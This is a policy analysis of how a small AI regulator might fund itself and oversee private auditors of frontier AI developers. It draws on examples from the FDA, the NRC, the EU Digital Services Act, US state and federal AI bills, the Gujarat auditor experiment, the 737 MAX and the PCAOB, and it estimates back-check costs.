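### How other regulators charge

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once took more than two years to approve a typical new drug. In 1992, Congress let it charge manufacturers, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines for its decisions. A full application cost $4.3 million in the 2025 fiscal year, whether or not the FDA approved the drug. Fees now supply about two thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. The law sets a minimum for Congress's contribution so that legislators can't let fees replace it.

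The fees sped up drug approval. GAO found that the median time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that faster access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that later proved unsafe.

The best evidence of harm concerns the review deadlines rather than the fees. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that manufacturers later withdrew drugs for safety reasons several times as often when the FDA had approved them in the last two months before a deadline. The FDA disputed some of the data. Drug companies also negotiate the deadlines and fees with the FDA every five years, which gives them a say in how the agency works.

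A fee of $4.3 million on each of the reference regulator's 24 releases would raise $103 million a year, nearly seven times its budget. But drug companies pay the FDA for a decision they need before they can sell a drug. An AI developer that needs no approval has much less reason to support a fee.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. It bills them for licence reviews and inspections, at $318 an hour in the 2025 fiscal year, and also charges roughly $5 million a year for each operating power reactor. If the reference regulator billed all 5,280 of its person-days at the NRC's hourly rate, it would collect about $13.4 million. This would not necessarily give it more to spend. The NRC's fees save taxpayers money by offsetting what Congress appropriates, but Congress still decides the size of the budget.

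The NRC has had its own problems with industry influence. In 2001, it let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio run about six weeks past its staff's proposed deadline for an inspection. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, down to a thin inner lining. The agency's inspector general concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to save the owner money, though the NRC's chairman disputed this. The NRC would have collected its fees either way, so the decision looks more like sympathy with the industry than an attempt to protect the agency's income.

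The EU's Digital Services Act is the closest model for AI because its levy falls on a small number of very large companies. Each year, the European Commission estimates the cost of supervising the largest online platforms and search engines and divides it among them by their number of EU users. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide annual profit. The levy came to about €45 million in its first year, close to the €46.5 million estimated for the whole AI Office. It has helped pay for a dedicated enforcement team, which took more than two years to produce the first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025.

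It is too early to say whether this levy encourages capture, but a formula gives companies less to bargain over than the FDA's negotiations do. The profit cap would suit AI badly, because a platform that makes a loss pays nothing, as Meta has complained, and an AI developer can spend billions on new models without making a profit. The levy also shows how easily a company can contest a charge. In September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the fees for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The court gave the Commission up to a year to correct the mistake.

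### Fees in AI laws

New York is the clearest example of a state charging AI developers. Governor Hochul signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, requires large developers to pay "pro rata shares" of all the direct and indirect costs of administering the law. A company that hasn't paid may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

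The fee provision doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to. If six developers split the reference regulator's $15 million equally, each would pay $2.5 million. That is 0.5% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, but 0.005% for one with revenue of $50 billion. Splitting the bill in proportion to revenue would be fairer, though computing power might be a better guide to how much supervision a company needs.

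The main federal proposal would charge for much less. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would create an under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department. Large developers would pay a registration fee that covers only the cost of the register, not the under secretary's more demanding jobs, such as writing the rules and overseeing private verifiers.

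The bill could also undo New York's arrangement. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would override closely related state laws, including RAISE. The one office with a secure source of income might therefore be replaced by a body that depends on Congress for funding each year. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. In Europe, the AI Act as adopted in 2024 created no levy on providers of general-purpose models.

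### California's verification organisations

California has started to build a market for private AI auditors. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law creates "independent verification organisations", which are auditors that the state has recognised as experts in assessing AI risks. Companies, partnerships, universities, nonprofits and individuals can apply for recognition.

California's Government Operations Agency must write the application rules and criteria for these organisations by 1 January 2028, according to the text of the law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that the state must certify the organisations by that date, but the law sets no deadline for approving any of them, so the first designations could come later.

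The criteria must cover an applicant's technical expertise and its independence from the companies it assesses. A verifier can accept market-rate payment from those companies if the payment doesn't depend on the result. However, a company can still choose a lenient verifier and drop a strict one.

The scheme is voluntary. A developer might hire a verifier to impress customers or to help defend itself in court, where an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that its model caused harm. Earlier drafts offered a stronger incentive. In one, listed in the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. This would have attracted more companies but also made a lenient certificate very valuable.

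The same history shows that earlier drafts would have let the state charge verifiers fees. The final law contains neither those fees nor an appropriation, so the agency has a new duty without new funding. Verifiers must report every year on their methods and funding, but the law doesn't require them to give the state their findings about individual companies.

A companion law, AB 1405, adds a registry of AI auditors. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the state must set it up by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not carry out audits needed for compliance with state law. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards are still developing.

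Illinois takes the opposite approach, requiring audits but limiting public access to the results. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed requirements for auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. But DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted reports. Illinois will therefore find it hard to judge how carefully an audit was done.

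### Licensed verifiers in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would require the biggest AI developers to retain a licensed private verifier. It covers companies that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's protections were adequate, which the bill defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Judging that is much harder than checking whether the company followed its own framework, which a separate annual audit would cover.

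Several details would help a small regulator. Verifiers would send their reports to the under secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit them first. The under secretary could see unredacted reports and supporting materials, and could order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the fault and recommended a suitable remedy.

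The bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", and acting consistently with the rules could not count as wilful misconduct. Some protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to become a verifier, since damages from one catastrophe could bankrupt a small firm. But the risk of being sued gives financial auditors a reason to be careful. With that risk mostly removed, verifiers' main reason to be careful would be the threat of losing their licence.

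The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft from the same two members, would have put the government's AI testing centre in charge of licensing, according to Transformer. It would not have required companies to follow their auditors' recommendations.

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) compares private verifiers with direct testing by that centre. Private firms might move faster than a government agency and be harder for the White House to influence. But they would have more trouble getting classified information, and because the companies pay them, they could end up approving models without properly checking them. Sexton also notes that neither bill requires anyone to decide before release whether a model should reach the public. Under either approach, he wants the centre to have at least $100 million a year.

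Private verification still costs public money. Six developers with two reports each would produce 12 a year. If each report took 25 person-days to review, as a developer's safety file does, the reference regulator would spend 300 person-days on them, or about 6% of its casework time. It would also have to license the verifiers and investigate complaints about them.

### Which checks to keep public

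Stein and colleagues would leave most black-box tests to private firms, along with audits of governance and security, which are already routine in other industries. They would involve public bodies in the deeper tests because mistakes could be very harmful, the tests expose sensitive information, and verifying a developer's claims is expensive.

This division would suit the reference regulator's staffing. If private auditors ran the routine capability tests, the technical time left for deeper work would rise from about 480 days a year to 1,440, or 60 days for each release.

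The objection is that staff learn what a normal result looks like by running routine tests. An official who has never run one may not notice when a private report is implausible. The regulator should therefore keep running some routine tests itself, and it can combine this with checking the auditors.

### The Gujarat auditor experiment

The strongest evidence on how to pay private auditors comes from Gujarat's pollution regulator, whose inspections Duflo and colleagues later studied. Since 1996, the state has required many industrial plants to hire an environmental auditor every year. The plants chose and paid their own auditors.

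Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. For a randomly chosen half, they made several changes at once:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned to repeat about a fifth of the auditors' measurements, chosen at random.
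4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the engineers.

The old system had largely failed. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. If every compliant plant passed, then 93 of every 100 plants passed, and 52 of those were over the limit. A pass therefore raised the probability that a plant complied only from 41% to 44%.

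Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. If the same reduction applied to particulates, only about 10 plants in 100 would pass falsely, and a plant that passed would have about an 80% chance of being compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the problem was how plants hired and paid auditors, not a few dishonest firms.

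Pollution also fell, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants. That fits the later finding that Gujarat's regulator reserved heavy penalties for extreme polluters, since an honest report put these plants at the greatest risk of being penalized.

The experiment can't cleanly show how much each change contributed, because the treated plants got nearly all of them together. The setting also made back-checks unusually easy, because an engineer can measure a chimney again and expect a similar result. An AI agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next, so a mismatch between two AI tests is weaker evidence that the first tester lied than a mismatch between two chimney readings.

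SB 813, the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act all let the developer choose its own auditor, so none of the American laws and bills described here copies the experiment's central feature.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers' employees to do part of its certification work. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, around 1,500 Boeing employees were doing this, and an FAA office of about 40 people oversaw them. That office was the same size as the reference regulator.

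The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down based on a single sensor. After two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, the Transportation Department's inspector general reviewed the aircraft's certification and found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By late 2016, Boeing was handling 79 of 91.

The division of work had some logic, because the FAA meant to delegate what it understood and considered low-risk. But Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not understand the final version. The officials who decided what training pilots needed thought MCAS operated only in rare, high-speed conditions. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived these officials.

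The people who did the delegated checks worked for the company whose schedule depended on the results. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure.

Delegation alone can't explain the failure. American aviation had an excellent safety record for years while manufacturers did much of the checking, and an outside AI auditor should be more independent than a Boeing employee. The more useful lesson for AI is that a delegated item can become dangerous after the regulator stops looking at it. A developer might give a model new tools or wider permissions months after an auditor has approved it. The regulator needs to be told about such changes and have the power to take the check back. The FRONTIER Act would partly allow this through its provision for extra assessments after a "substantial modification".

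### Inspecting the auditors

After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 as a permanent body to oversee financial auditors. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Companies pay for it through a compulsory fee, mostly based on their stock-market value, so the board doesn't depend on voluntary payments from the firms it inspects.

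Inspectors review only parts of an audit, usually the riskier ones, and examine whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. They found too little evidence in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These rates overstate the problem across all audits, because inspectors concentrate on difficult cases. A company's accounts can also be correct even if its audit was deficient.

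Some evidence suggests that inspections improve auditing. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those in countries whose governments refused it access. Auditors that the board could inspect were more likely to report serious weaknesses in a client's controls and doubts about its survival. Countries that refused access may differ in other ways, but the result fits what happened in Gujarat.

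The board's inspection plans have also leaked. Former PCAOB employees who had joined KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG used the lists to improve its files before the inspections, and paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI regulator whose staff often move to audit firms faces the same risk. It could reduce the risk by choosing each back-check at random, and only after the auditor had handed over its final report and working papers.

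The PCAOB, with a budget of about $400 million in 2025, is far larger than the reference regulator. But it oversees the auditors of thousands of companies, while an AI regulator would have only a few verifiers to inspect.

### What back-checks would cost

If developers paid for a private audit of each of the 24 major releases at the lowest assurance level (AAL-1), each audit would cost them an estimated $300,000 to $600,000. A regulator that back-checked 20% of these audits would check an average of 4.8 a year. The cost of these checks would depend mainly on how much of each audit the regulator repeated.

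A partial repeat could reuse methods already priced for the reference regulator. Staff would spend ten person-days reading the auditor's file and five on interviews and writing up. They would repeat the capability tests for one danger (40 person-days and $15,600 to $65,600) and check 299 random records (15 person-days). Contractors would run a short red-teaming exercise for $24,000. The total is 70 person-days and about $40,000 to $90,000 per audit. The figures in the other two rows are based on ten person-days of staff time per audit.

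| Type of back-check | Person-days a year | Share of casework | Computing and contractors a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the auditor's file only | 48 | 1% | – |
| Repeat part of the audit | 336 | 6% | $190,000–$430,000 |
| Hire a second firm to repeat it all | 48 | 1% | $1.4–$2.9 million |

Partial repeats would cost roughly $0.8 million to $1.1 million a year, including staff time at about $1,900 a day. This is 6% to 7% of the regulator's budget and about a tenth of what the developers would pay their auditors. Reading the file is much cheaper, but the regulator would miss a convincing fabrication, just as it would if it read a developer's own documents.

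Partial repeats would use about 215 technical days. If private auditors did the routine capability tests, the regulator would still have more than 1,200 technical days for its own deeper tests, or about 50 for each release.

Whether 20% is enough depends on who chooses the auditor. Suppose that an auditor has n clients of equal value, and that a client leaves if it gets a bad report. Honesty then costs the auditor one client. If it passes a false claim instead, it has a chance c of getting caught, losing its licence and losing all n clients. Honesty pays when

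c × n > 1, or c > 1/n.

If the regulator back-checks 20% of audits and finds half the faults, the chance of getting caught, c, is 10%. An auditor would then need more than ten clients for honesty to be more profitable, but there are only six developers. An auditor that passed false claims on all four of a client's yearly releases would have a 34% chance of getting caught, so having three clients would be enough to deter it. An auditor deciding whether to report a single important fault would still do better by keeping quiet.

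If the regulator assigns auditors at random and a central fund pays them, an auditor loses no money by honestly reporting bad results, and even a small chance of losing its licence makes lying a poor choice. The fund would need $7.2 million to $14.4 million a year, or $1.2 million to $2.4 million from each developer. The legislature would have to let the regulator spend this money on audits in addition to its normal budget.

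Few firms can audit a frontier model, and conflicts of interest would exclude some of them from particular cases. Even with only two qualified firms, assigning one at random would stop a developer from rewarding the more lenient one. If only one firm were qualified, the regulator would have to rely on back-checks, and could hardly revoke that firm's licence because no other firm could do the audits.
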